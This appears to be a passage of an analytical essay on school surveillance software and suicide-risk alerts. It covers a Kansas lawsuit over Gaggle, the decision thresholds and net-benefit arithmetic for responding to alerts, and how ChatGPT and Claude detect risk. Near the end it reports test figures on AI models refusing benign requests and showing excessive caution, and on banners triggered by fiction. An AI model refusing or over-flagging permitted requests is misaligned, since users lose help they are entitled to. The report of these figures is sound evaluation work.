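Vratil rejected the argument on April 8, 2026. Apart from changing vendors, she wrote, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. The speech and search claims against the district therefore continue. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026) explains that she also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring, because it no longer affects them.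 Only students still enrolled can now ask the court to stop it, and in a long case they could all graduate before a ruling, leaving no one entitled to that order.

The same ruling found that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act by failing to respond properly to student journalists' requests for records about the switch. According to the lawsuit, after a student made an earlier request for records about Gaggle, Gaggle blocked the district's emails to that student in 2024 because of the words the records contained.

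In June 2026 Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 in the students' legal fees. That is over three times the saving from the new vendor. The penalty is for withholding records, and no court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful. The jury trial is due to start on January 4, 2027.

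### How much privacy a school account should offer

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Bryan and Lurye that open free expression "really can't happen on the school system's computers", and that a school will be held liable if a student makes a threat there. This rule is reasonable for a student with her own laptop. Many adults accept that an employer can read their work email, and they write their private letters elsewhere. The rule is much harsher on a student whose only computer is a school Chromebook, because she may have nowhere else to write privately.

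Many adults support schools' monitoring of students' social media. Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity*, surveyed 529 people in October 2019 and asked them to rate their support from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Teachers averaged 4.92, parents 4.91, school administrators 4.76, and young adults aged 18 to 22 averaged 3.84. Supporters in every group tended to cite school safety.

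These averages show lukewarm support among the adults and mild opposition among the young, who were also the most polarized. The survey is a limited guide to the monitoring of school accounts today because it took place before the pandemic put a school laptop in most students' hands, asked about social media posts, and included only 41 administrators. Burke and colleagues also measured opinions, so the young adults' lower score doesn't show that any of them wrote less. In their comments, some worried that monitoring erodes trust between students and their schools, a possible harm that the scores don't measure.

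Support can also depend on what a school does with an alert. In the 2021 survey, 61 percent of parents and 57 percent of teachers said monitoring could cause students long-term harm if schools used it for discipline or took its results out of context. The mother of the Vancouver short-story writer worried about privacy but praised the effort to keep students safe, saying she would like to avoid a school shooting or suicide.

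Some students, like those in Neosho who set off alerts on purpose, want the school to read what they write. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle schooler who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with campus staff, knowing that one of them would read it. The former superintendent called this the student's way of asking for help. Counselors in Vancouver found that even a mistaken alert can start a useful conversation. Unlike the Highline student, though, the students in most of these cases discovered the monitoring when someone called them in.

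The law professor Danielle Citron, in *The Surveilled Student*, objects to continuous monitoring even where it works. She argues that adolescents are still working out who they are and need what she calls intimate privacy, the ability to decide who has access to their thoughts, bodies and relationships. They try out ideas and identities they may later drop. A student who expects an adult to read every attempt will make fewer, and Citron thinks disabled and LGBTQ students are especially likely to censor themselves because they have more to fear from judgment. Constant monitoring also undermines schools' duty to prepare citizens who can speak for themselves.

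The main strength of the argument against monitoring students' writing is that it doesn't depend on false alarms, since even a perfect detector would read students' diaries. The evidence that monitoring stops students from exploring is weaker, because it rests largely on what students report. Still, a gay teenager with hostile parents clearly has a reason to keep his diary off a school account. In the Vancouver records, at least six students' writing had potentially outed them to school officials. Reporters could read it too, because the district accidentally released almost 3,500 unredacted documents.

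Citron, who rejects a straight choice between safety and privacy, argues that schools should refuse the software until its makers show that continuous tracking makes students safer and that the software is designed to limit the harm to privacy, expression and equality. A vendor could fairly reply that it can't demonstrate a benefit if no school may use the product. A trial in a few willing districts would meet that objection, with families informed beforehand and an outside team tracking both rescues and students' willingness to seek help.

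Durham, North Carolina, piloted Gaggle in 2021. A teacher had promised students confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, but Gaggle alerted school officials to something private that one of them had written. According to a classmate, nobody in the room, including the teacher, knew about the pilot. An advocate also told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Surveys showed that most staff found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it because members decided it wasn't worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

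## Setting a threshold when the two errors have different costs

A district that keeps its monitoring software has to weigh help against risk, as the Durham board did, but for every alert. It has to decide how likely danger must be before someone talks to the student, phones her parents or sends the police.

A simple rule from decision theory uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the person is in danger.
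- *L* is the loss to expect if she is in danger and nobody responds.
- *e* is the share of that loss that the response averts.
- *h* is the harm that the response does to anyone who receives it, in danger or not.

On average, a response averts a loss of p × e × L and does harm h. It is worth making when p × e × L exceeds h, so the threshold for p is h ÷ (e × L).

As an invented example, suppose an awkward talk with a counselor does one unit of harm and the loss, L, is 1,000 units. If the talk averts a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. A police visit that averts the same share but does 20 times the harm has a threshold of 20 percent. If the essay about the grandfather means a 3 percent chance that the girl is in danger, a counselor should talk to her and nobody should call the police.

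*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1 percent of patients a side effect that is just as bad. It is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent, because at that level the drug prevents heart attacks in 1 percent of patients, the same share that get the side effect. If the drug worked twice as well, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

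### One threshold for each response

If a district uses a single cutoff and calls the police about every nighttime alert above it, it is applying the threshold for involving a counselor to the decision to call the police. The two thresholds should differ as much as the harms and benefits of the two responses do.

A response can pass its own threshold and still be worse than a gentler one. At a probability of 30 percent, the police visit in the invented example averts 30 units of loss and does 20 units of harm, for a net gain of 10. The talk averts the same 30 units and does 1 unit of harm, for a net gain of 29. The visit is better only if it averts more of the loss than the talk does. If it averted 30 percent and the talk still averted 10 percent, the visit would be better at any probability above 9.5 percent, which is its extra harm of 19 units divided by its extra benefit of 200.

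These figures depend on timing. If the student attempts suicide on Sunday night, a talk on Monday averts none of the loss, but an officer who arrives in time might avert half of it. The threshold for sending the officer is then only 4 percent.

No threshold can justify a response that doesn't work. If a visit averted only 1 percent of the loss, the formula would give a threshold of 200 percent, which no probability can reach. When e is zero, the size of L makes no difference, so the response can't be justified by how terrible a suicide is, the point people usually make in defending a low threshold. If e is negative, as the Allegheny County study suggests it is for forced hospitalization in doubtful cases, a larger L makes the response worse.

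### Net benefit

A district also needs to know whether a whole batch of alerts does more good than harm. Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, answers this by converting false positives into the currency of true positives:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people monitored, and t is the threshold for the response. The exchange rate t/(1 − t) follows from the rule above, because responding to a student in danger gains e × L − h and responding to one who isn't loses h. For the counselor's talk, the gain is 99 and the loss is 1, so 99 needless talks cancel out one useful talk. This matches t/(1 − t), which is 1/99 when t is 1 percent.

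The table applies this to the invented district of 10,000 students, where the software raises 40 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any test with two simple policies: responding to everyone, and responding to nobody, which always scores zero.

| Threshold for the response | Net benefit of responding to alerts, per 10,000 students | Net benefit of responding to everyone, per 10,000 students |
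|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 40 | 45 |
| 1% | 39 | −51 |
| 20% | 15 | −2,438 |
| 40% | −27 | −6,583 |

At a threshold of 1 percent, the alerts are worth as much as finding 39 students in danger with no false alarms. Because the talk averts only a tenth of the loss, this benefit is smaller than 39 rescues. At 40 percent, the district would do better to ignore the alerts than to give all 140 students the same harsh response. The two options break even at about 29 percent, which is the alerts' positive predictive value (PPV).

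For an almost harmless measure (the top row), such as printing a helpline number on student ID cards, reaching every student is better than reaching only the flagged ones, because it includes the ten whom the software misses. It also requires no monitoring.

These calculations leave out harm to students who never trigger an alert, such as those who stop writing about their lives. Vickers and colleagues account for the harm of a test itself by asking how many people it would be acceptable to test, with a perfect test, to find one true case. They then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. If a school board would accept monitoring 500 students to find one in danger, the deduction is 20 per 10,000, and the net benefit falls from 39 per 10,000 to 19. If it would accept monitoring only 200, the deduction is 50 per 10,000, and the program does net harm even with the gentlest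 response to alerts.

Vickers and colleagues warn against using such figures to choose the threshold. The threshold has to be chosen first, by weighing harms and benefits, before anyone can assess whether the product is useful at that level. For example, a vendor that shows its product has a positive net benefit at 1 percent should not advise schools to respond at 1 percent on that basis.

### How accurate a prediction must be to pay for itself

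*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) does this kind of calculation with real costs. It simulates US adults with a primary care doctor. A hypothetical model flags some of them, and each flagged patient gets a $76 evaluation and an offer of help.

One version provides a safety plan with a few follow-up phone calls, which costs $96 and, in pooled trials of similar programs, cut suicide attempts by 17 percent. The other provides cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which costs $1,088 and cut attempts by 53 percent. Ross and colleagues called a program cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

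| Requirement at 95% specificity | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV for a suicide attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV for a death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.15% |

With a PPV of 0.8 percent, 124 of every 125 flagged patients would not attempt suicide in the following year. The calls prevent about one attempt in six, so a clinic would have to flag roughly 750 people to prevent one attempt, at a cost of about $130,000. This can still be worth the money because about one attempt in 11 in the model is fatal.

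The results match the simple formula. When Ross and colleagues halved the effect of the calls, the PPV required for attempts doubled to 1.6 percent. When they halved or doubled the population's suicide risk, the required PPV barely changed. The base rate affects how many flagged people are in danger, but not how likely danger must be for a response to be worthwhile.

PPV is an average over everyone flagged, so a program can break even overall even if flagging the patients just above its cutoff costs more than the benefit is worth. Raising the cutoff would then improve the program.

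The harm in this model is almost entirely financial, plus patients' time when the researchers count costs to society. Ross and colleagues left out stigma, and side benefits such as less depression, because they had no data on these effects in primary care. They also omitted the costs of training staff and fitting a prediction model into a clinic's routine. The simulation doesn't include loss of trust in doctors, encounters with police or forced hospitalization.

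For comparison, Ross and colleagues point out that US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6 to 2 percent. A 1 or 2 percent threshold looks ordinary by that standard, but a student can't refuse a police visit the way a patient can refuse pills.

The benefits were uncertain too, because most of the evidence that the help works came from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Ross and colleagues therefore thought it was too early to adopt any model on a large scale, and noted that a trial among outpatients was under way.

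*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports that trial's results. Four US health systems randomized 18,882 patients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. They offered one group care management, meaning outreach and help with follow-up care, and another an online course in skills from dialectical behavior therapy, such as mindfulness and paced breathing. The third group continued with usual care. According to the protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the health systems assigned patients automatically, so the trial measured the effect of offering help, whether or not patients took it up.

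Over 18 months, 172 patients in the care management group and 206 in the skills group harmed themselves, compared with 162 in usual care. Each group had about 6,200 patients. In the formula, e was about zero for care management and negative for the skills course, which raised the risk of self-harm by an estimated 29 percent. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 64 percent, but the trial gives no evidence that the course helped.

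This doesn't refute the simulation, because only 31 percent of patients took part in care management, mostly through online messages, while Ross and colleagues assumed that 99 percent would accept a safety plan and phone calls. Gregory Simon and colleagues wrote that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2022). But these patients had said they were suicidal, and the help they were offered still failed to protect them. A school can't assume that a talk with a counselor or a call to parents averts a tenth of the loss, or any of it, until someone tests it.

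### Whether a low PPV rules a system out

Spittal and colleagues consider current prediction models too inaccurate to guide screening or treatment. They compared the models with 12 principles for a sound screening program. The models fully met one, which is that researchers understand the condition's epidemiology well enough. They argue that if services reserve intensive help for the people with the highest scores, most of that help goes to people who may not need it.

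Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) had already made the opposing case in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, arguing that a PPV is meaningless without considering the response to a positive result. They say a low PPV may be acceptable if being labeled high-risk does no harm and the help has other benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths. Fazel has a stake in the argument because he helped develop OxSATS, a calculator that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm, but the point is correct and follows from the formula.

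Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. With a likelihood ratio of 10, Spittal and colleagues get a PPV of 0.1 percent for suicide in the general population. That is still above the 0.07 percent at which phone calls become cost-effective in the simulation by Ross and colleagues. Judging the same alerts by attempts instead of deaths would make their PPV about 11 times as high.

Spittal and colleagues respond to the simulation by pointing out that a model with a sensitivity of 17 percent misses 83 percent of the people who will make an attempt, many of whom could have benefited from help. How much this matters depends on what would happen without the model.

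Among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, about 16 percent harm themselves again within a year. Given the accuracy Spittal and colleagues found, even the patients whom a model rates low-risk would have a risk of about 10 percent, far above the 1.7 percent at which therapy becomes cost-effective. All of these patients should therefore be offered therapy, whatever their score. Spittal and colleagues recommend a needs assessment and effective aftercare for everyone in this group, and Nielssen and colleagues want an adequate standard of care for all mental health patients. Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*.

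A school can't give therapy to 10,000 students to reach the 50 who are in danger. Without some way of choosing whom to help, most of the 50 would get nothing. A detection system that finds only a minority of them is therefore an improvement, provided nobody treats the absence of an alert as proof that a student is safe.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel's defense of a low PPV depends on the response being harmless, so it becomes an argument for caution when an alert leads to a police visit. At a PPV of 0.8 percent, officers would have to visit about 750 homes to prevent one attempt, assuming the visits prevented attempts as well as the phone calls do. In the invented district, even a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a PPV of only 5 percent, well below the 20 percent threshold for a visit.

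The conclusion of Spittal and colleagues fits such cases, but it concerns long-range forecasts from records. The weakness of those forecasts does not justify withholding help from a student whose message says goodbye and gives tonight as the time. If such a message has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability of danger in the same district is 83 percent, and an officer who arrives in time can prevent much of the loss.

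The formula can also be used in reverse to find what a policy assumes. Suppose a district sends police in response to alerts, only 7 percent of which are correct, and agrees that a visit does 20 units of harm. To defend the policy, the district has to believe that a visit averts at least 29 percent of the loss. If nobody in the district can give a reason to believe that, the district has no basis for the policy.

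*Suicide prediction models*, a critical review of the research, recommends tying every prediction tool to a specific decision and judging it by net benefit rather than by sensitivity or PPV. It acknowledges that the necessary evidence on whether preventive help works does not yet exist. Until it does, a net benefit figure for suicide alerts is partly a guess, though others can check it.

### When a score is not a probability

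A threshold of 20 percent is useful only if the scores are calibrated, and training on artificially balanced data inflates them. If half the training posts are suicidal, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, may be accurate for those posts. In a district where one student in 200 is in danger, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4 percent. A principal who reads 0.9 as "90 percent likely" would call the police when the evidence justifies only a talk with the student.

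The usual accuracy measures don't detect poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its C index doesn't change, but a man with a 40 percent risk hears that it is 4 percent and turns down a biopsy he needs. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that eight of ten earlier reviews of suicide prediction models looked only at how well the models ranked or classified people and didn't mention calibration.

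School products often give a label such as "active planning" instead of a probability, so there is no calibration to check. A district can estimate the probability itself by recording how alerts at each level turn out. If counselors find that 12 of the last 100 alerts at the top level concerned students in danger, 12 percent is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next one does too. The estimate will be too low if some students hid their thoughts, but it is better than guessing from the label.

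A probability also lets clinicians use more judgment than a category does. Seyedsalehi and Fazel object that sorting people into high and low risk treats two people with almost the same risk as very different if they fall on either side of a cutoff. They suggest that a clinician might set a higher threshold for referring a patient who has strong support at home. In the formula, that patient has a lower e, because a referral adds less to the help she already has.

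### Too few people to review the alerts

The simple rule assumes that someone has time for every alert above the threshold. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, write that the health systems they work with also consider their capacity when choosing a cutoff. The researchers tested cutoffs that flag the top 1, 5, 10 or 25 percent of visits. Such a cutoff keeps the workload predictable, but it flags about the same number of people whether the risk among them is high or low.

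If a counselor has time for ten alerts a week and the tenth most serious alert has a probability of 5 percent, her threshold is 5 percent, even if the formula gives a different number. This is acceptable as long as the school admits that the threshold depends on staffing. A student at 4 percent hasn't been found safe, and the school would talk to her if it had another counselor.

When time is short, a counselor may do more good by first seeing a student who is less likely to be in danger. One student may have a 10 percent chance of being in danger but already see a therapist, so a talk with the counselor would avert only 5 percent of the loss. Another may have a 6 percent chance but nobody to turn to, so a talk would avert 20 percent. With L at 1,000, the talk would avert an expected loss of 5 units for the first student and 12 for the second.

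Psychiatrists are having a similar argument about OxSATS. In *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools*, Cockburn and Large tried the calculator on eight fictional patients. They worry, among other things, that it would give older men priority over younger women, because age and sex are linked to suicide risk. Webb and Fazel (2026) reply in *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* that this confuses the accuracy of a prediction with the fairness of an allocation. A service could accept the prediction and still give priority to younger patients, who have more years to lose, or to women, whose mental health it has neglected.

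The distinction is sound, and Webb and Fazel are right that clinicians had to ration care before risk calculators existed. But Cockburn and Large also fear that staff will defer to the score and stop making the separate judgment about fairness. Webb and Fazel agree that this is a risk and want studies of how clinicians use the tool. A school employee with 28 alerts a week and no clinical training seems even more likely to defer to the score.

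Adding a reviewer can raise the PPV enough to justify a stronger response, but probably not to the 78 percent calculated earlier, which assumed that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the software's. Suppose 60 of the 100 false alarms are passages of grief or fiction that look like despair when someone sees only two sentences. If the reviewer forwards half of these and 4 of the other 40, 34 false alarms get through along with 36 correct alerts, for a PPV of 51 percent. A vendor that tests its reviewers on ordinary student writing won't notice this higher error rate, because most of the harmless texts in such a test are easy to judge, and the software has already removed the easy ones from the reviewers' real work.

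The full essay, the wording of the assignment or a teacher who knows the student would each provide evidence that the software didn't have, while a second reviewer who reads the same two sentences would add little.

### Costs that fall on different people

The formula adds up harms and benefits as if one person received them all. This is nearly true of the heart drug, since the patient who risks the side effect is also the one who may avoid a heart attack, and she can decide how much each matters to her. With a school alert, the student who benefits from a low threshold is usually not one of the students harmed by false alarms, and none of them chooses the threshold.

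The school sets the threshold, but the two errors affect it differently than they affect the student. A missed case can bring a lawsuit and leave staff with lasting guilt, while most of the harm of a false alarm falls on the student and her family. If a police visit does 20 units of harm but the school bears only one of them, the threshold that suits the school is 1 percent instead of 20 percent. This can happen even if nobody at the school is callous. A district can correct for it by letting students and parents help set the thresholds, and by counting the harm of false alarms as carefully as it counts rescues.

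The average harm can also be far too low an estimate for a particular student. A call home may do one unit of harm in most families and 50 units in a family that would throw a teenager out for being gay. If the benefit is the same, the threshold for that call would be 50 percent instead of 1 percent. A school that knows about the danger at home should call another adult instead.

A deeper objection is that consent and rights shouldn't be traded against benefits at all. On this view, holding a healthy person in a hospital against her will wrongs her, even if the same policy helps somebody else. A very large L shows why the objection has force. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, and the police visit still averts a tenth of it and does 20 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent. The average student in the invented district has a 0.5 percent chance of being in danger, so by the formula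 the police should visit all 10,000 homes.

One reply is that h is too low in this example. Police visits and forced hospital stays can themselves lead to deaths, so anyone who raises the value of a life has to raise the harm of the response too. This is correct, and it makes the conclusion less extreme. But then only an estimate of how often such visits go wrong protects 9,950 students from a pointless police visit, and better police training would weaken that protection.

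Treating consent as absolute also has unacceptable results. Most people would want someone to break down the door if a student had already begun an attempt, even if she refused help. A workable position is to rule out responses that violate rights and use the formula to choose among the rest. A district could decide, for example, that a score alone never justifies a forced examination, and that police may go to a home without the family's consent only when the student's own words point to an attempt within hours. This rule will sometimes fail a student whose score was the only sign of danger. The district should openly accept that when it adopts the rule, because otherwise the first such death will create pressure to lower every threshold at once.

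## How AI assistants detect and respond to suicide risk

When a school's software flags "I won't be here on Monday", someone has to find the student and ask what she meant. An AI assistant that is sent the same message can ask her in its next reply, and it may also have weeks of her earlier conversations to compare the message with.

The user's answer is new evidence, which a second reviewer of the same sentence could not provide. Suppose the chance that she is suicidal is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and she says she is fine. In the meta-analysis that Dobin and Brent cite, slightly more than half of suicidal people did not disclose their thoughts. Nearly everyone who isn't suicidal would say they were fine, so a suicidal person is about half as likely to give that answer as someone who isn't. The odds fall to roughly 1 to 18, or 5 percent. A detailed account of a trip to a cousin's wedding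 would lower them further. People may be more or less candid with a chatbot than with a clinician, so this is only a rough guide.

A conversation can also reveal what kind of help someone needs. Zhu, Qian and Yan (2026) point out in *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* that a classifier only produces a label, while a conversational system can ask what came before an episode of self-harm and what has changed since. Their paper is mainly about people who injure themselves without wanting to die, some to escape unbearable feelings and others to punish themselves. A risk score doesn't distinguish between these motives, which may call for different treatment. They propose this use of conversation as a research agenda, because trials of mental health chatbots have mostly concerned depression and anxiety and don't show that such questioning is safe for people who self-harm.

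ChatGPT already uses earlier conversations to recognize serious risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of such risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A request for help finding a cat a new home looks ordinary on its own, but it may be a warning sign if the user wrote a few days earlier that nothing had mattered since her divorce.

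Mistakes in the notes can also affect later conversations. If a user writes about a despairing character in their novel on Monday and the note omits that the despair is fictional, a harmless question on Thursday may get a crisis response. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it is little evidence of how the notes affect people writing fiction.

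### The model and the classifier

Claude.ai has two layers of suicide-risk detection. The first is Claude, the model that writes the replies. Anthropic trains it by rewarding appropriate answers and gives it standing instructions on sensitive conversations. The second is a small classifier that scans the conversation and triggers a help banner when it detects risk.

The two layers can respond differently to the same message even when both work as intended. If a novelist asks for help with the line "'I want to die,' said Mara", Claude may just edit the dialogue while the classifier puts up a banner. The banner is meant to appear for fiction about suicide and, according to Anthropic, for requests for advice on helping someone else. The girl who asks what to tell her suicidal friend would also see it, and she might need the crisis line number.

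An unneeded banner has little downside for the user. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss the banner, and it doesn't affect her account. It links to helplines and a safety-planning tool, and the organizations that run them receive nothing from the conversation. Anthropic says it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who needs it.

After a banner appears, another won't appear for about two hours. This spares the novelist repeated interruptions, but if she starts writing about her own despair an hour later, she sees no second banner and relies on the model to detect the change.

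OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models to respond with empathy, refuse instructions for self-harm and refer people to helplines, such as 988 in the US and Samaritans in the UK. Classifiers block replies that break the safety rules, and OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. Another monitoring system can send a conversation to human reviewers. A false positive there is more serious because it can lead to a message to the user's friend or parent.

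### Trusted Contact from invitation to message

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026. To turn it on, an adult user nominates one other adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If the person declines or doesn't answer, the feature stays off and the user can choose someone else. It works only on personal accounts, so a conversation in an employer's ChatGPT workspace never leads to an alert to a trusted contact.

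Once the contact has accepted, automated monitoring looks for conversations that suggest a serious risk. If it flags one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact directly. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human reviewers receive the flagged conversation only after the user has received this notice.

A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation and decides whether the concern is serious, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they think it is, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The message says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no part of the conversation. The sample version also warns that the system may have misread the person.

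A ChatGPT user chooses who receives an alert and learns of the flag before that person does. Samaritans Radar, by contrast, sent alerts to followers whom the monitored person had not chosen and who might wish her harm. If the flagged text is from a play the ChatGPT user is writing, she can phone the friend she chose and explain before any message arrives. But she sees the notice even if the reviewer later dismisses the flag, so a false positive can make her more guarded the next time she writes, even if her friend is never alerted.

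The message to the friend leaves out the conversation, which protects the user's privacy but makes false alarms harder to recognize. The friend is told only the general reason for the alert and can't tell whether the user wrote a monologue for the stage or a farewell. If the user doesn't answer her phone, the friend may call emergency services, as the message advises when someone fears for her immediate safety. The dispatcher will want to know what she wrote and when, but the friend won't know. OpenAI's alert can therefore lead to a welfare check even if OpenAI never contacts the police.

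OpenAI seems to have narrowed the target since the launch. The original announcement covered users who discuss harming themselves, while the current help page refers to suicide. The difference could be large, since about 17 to 18 percent of adolescents worldwide have injured themselves without suicidal intent, according to Zhu and colleagues, and the behavior isn't confined to teenagers. A narrower target avoids some false alarms, but because people who injure themselves have a higher risk of later suicide attempts, it also misses some who could use a friend's call.

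Most of these steps don't help someone who never finds the setting. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that setup may be hard for a person in crisis, who has to find the feature, choose somebody and wait for an answer.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced its alerts to parents in September 2025, before Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current alerts, which differ from Trusted Contact in several ways.

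| | Trusted Contact | Parental notification |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Adults who have chosen a contact | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's |
| Default | Off until the contact accepts | On once the accounts are linked |
| Reason for an alert | Serious concern about suicide | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, or an account closed over violence |
| Human review before the alert | Yes | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating |
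| Conversation included | No | No |
| How to leave | User or contact can end it | Teenager or parent can unlink, and the parent learns if the teenager does |

The help page doesn't mention warning the teenager before notifying a parent. Without a warning, the teenager can't clear up a mistake first, though a warning might also lead a suicidal teenager to hide what is happening.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it may sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. This is probably right for most families, but it is less convincing for teenagers who confide in a chatbot because of what happens at home. An adult with an abusive brother can choose a friend to receive alerts instead, but a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's can only unlink it, which notifies the parent. Meta's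 planned parental alerts for its own AI could raise the same problem.

### OpenAI's policy on calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. It said it might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

When it announced parental controls a month later, OpenAI said it was working out when to make an exception and contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. The headline of a news story about the new rules, *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, made the change sound broader and more settled than it was.

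In April 2026, OpenAI still distinguished between harm to others and harm to oneself. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. Neither this document nor OpenAI's current page on parental controls describes a finished procedure for cases where a teenager's parents can't be reached.

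The stated policy for adults has not changed, but it doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The privacy terms for Trusted Contact allow OpenAI to share information related to the feature with authorities when required by law or necessary for safety.

### What a 0.1 percent error rate means for a billion users

Most published figures are still based on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR used the company's data to estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT has grown since then, and by September 2026 OpenAI was claiming over 1 billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now have such conversations.

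Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of those 1.5 million people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Each week, it would correctly flag 1.2 million people and produce about 1 million false positives, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55 percent.

That is acceptable if the response is a helpline number. An alert to a friend should have a narrower target, such as people in immediate danger. If one in 10,000 of a billion users is in immediate danger in a given week, and the error rates stay the same, the detector finds 80,000 of those 100,000 people and still raises about 1 million false flags. The PPV drops to 7 percent. Reviewing the false flags at five minutes each would occupy about 2,100 full-time reviewers for the week.

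An opt-in requirement makes the review workload manageable. If 1 percent of users had a trusted contact, the same error rate would produce about 10,000 false flags a week, enough work for 21 reviewers. People who choose to enroll are probably more likely than average to be at risk, which would raise the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct.

The result is much worse if the 0.1 percent false-positive rate applies to messages. At an assumed 50 messages per user per week, the detector would check 50 billion messages each week and wrongly flag about 50 million. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, or 25 million in this example. If the detector caught 80 percent of those, its PPV would be 29 percent.

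If OpenAI changed its policy on contacting police and reported one in every 1,000 of the 1.5 million users to emergency services each week, it would make about 78,000 reports a year. Facebook's last published count was 3,500 reports.

### What the companies' own tests measure

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for several kinds of tests, all run without the standing instructions that Claude has on Claude.ai. The models in the table date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released newer ones.

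| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to one message showing clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Refusal of one benign request | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0% |
| Appropriate behavior over a longer conversation | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Appropriate reply when taking over a troubled real conversation | 91% | 73% | 36% |

For the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older Claude models had handled badly, and had Opus 4.5 continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This tests how well the model recovers from poor earlier replies, so the 91 percent result doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 would fail 9 percent of people who came to it in distress.

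Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.075 percent for benign requests, or about one in 1,300, and gave a question about suicide prevention research as an example of such a request. It classed fiction and indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous requests and gave no refusal rate for them, so the published figure leaves out the texts that detectors most often misread. The figure also doesn't count the banners that Claude.ai can show alongside a helpful answer.

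The longer conversations test for both missed danger and excessive caution. Anthropic checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided refusing or revealing too much. Opus 4.5 fell short in 14 percent of scenarios, but that score doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

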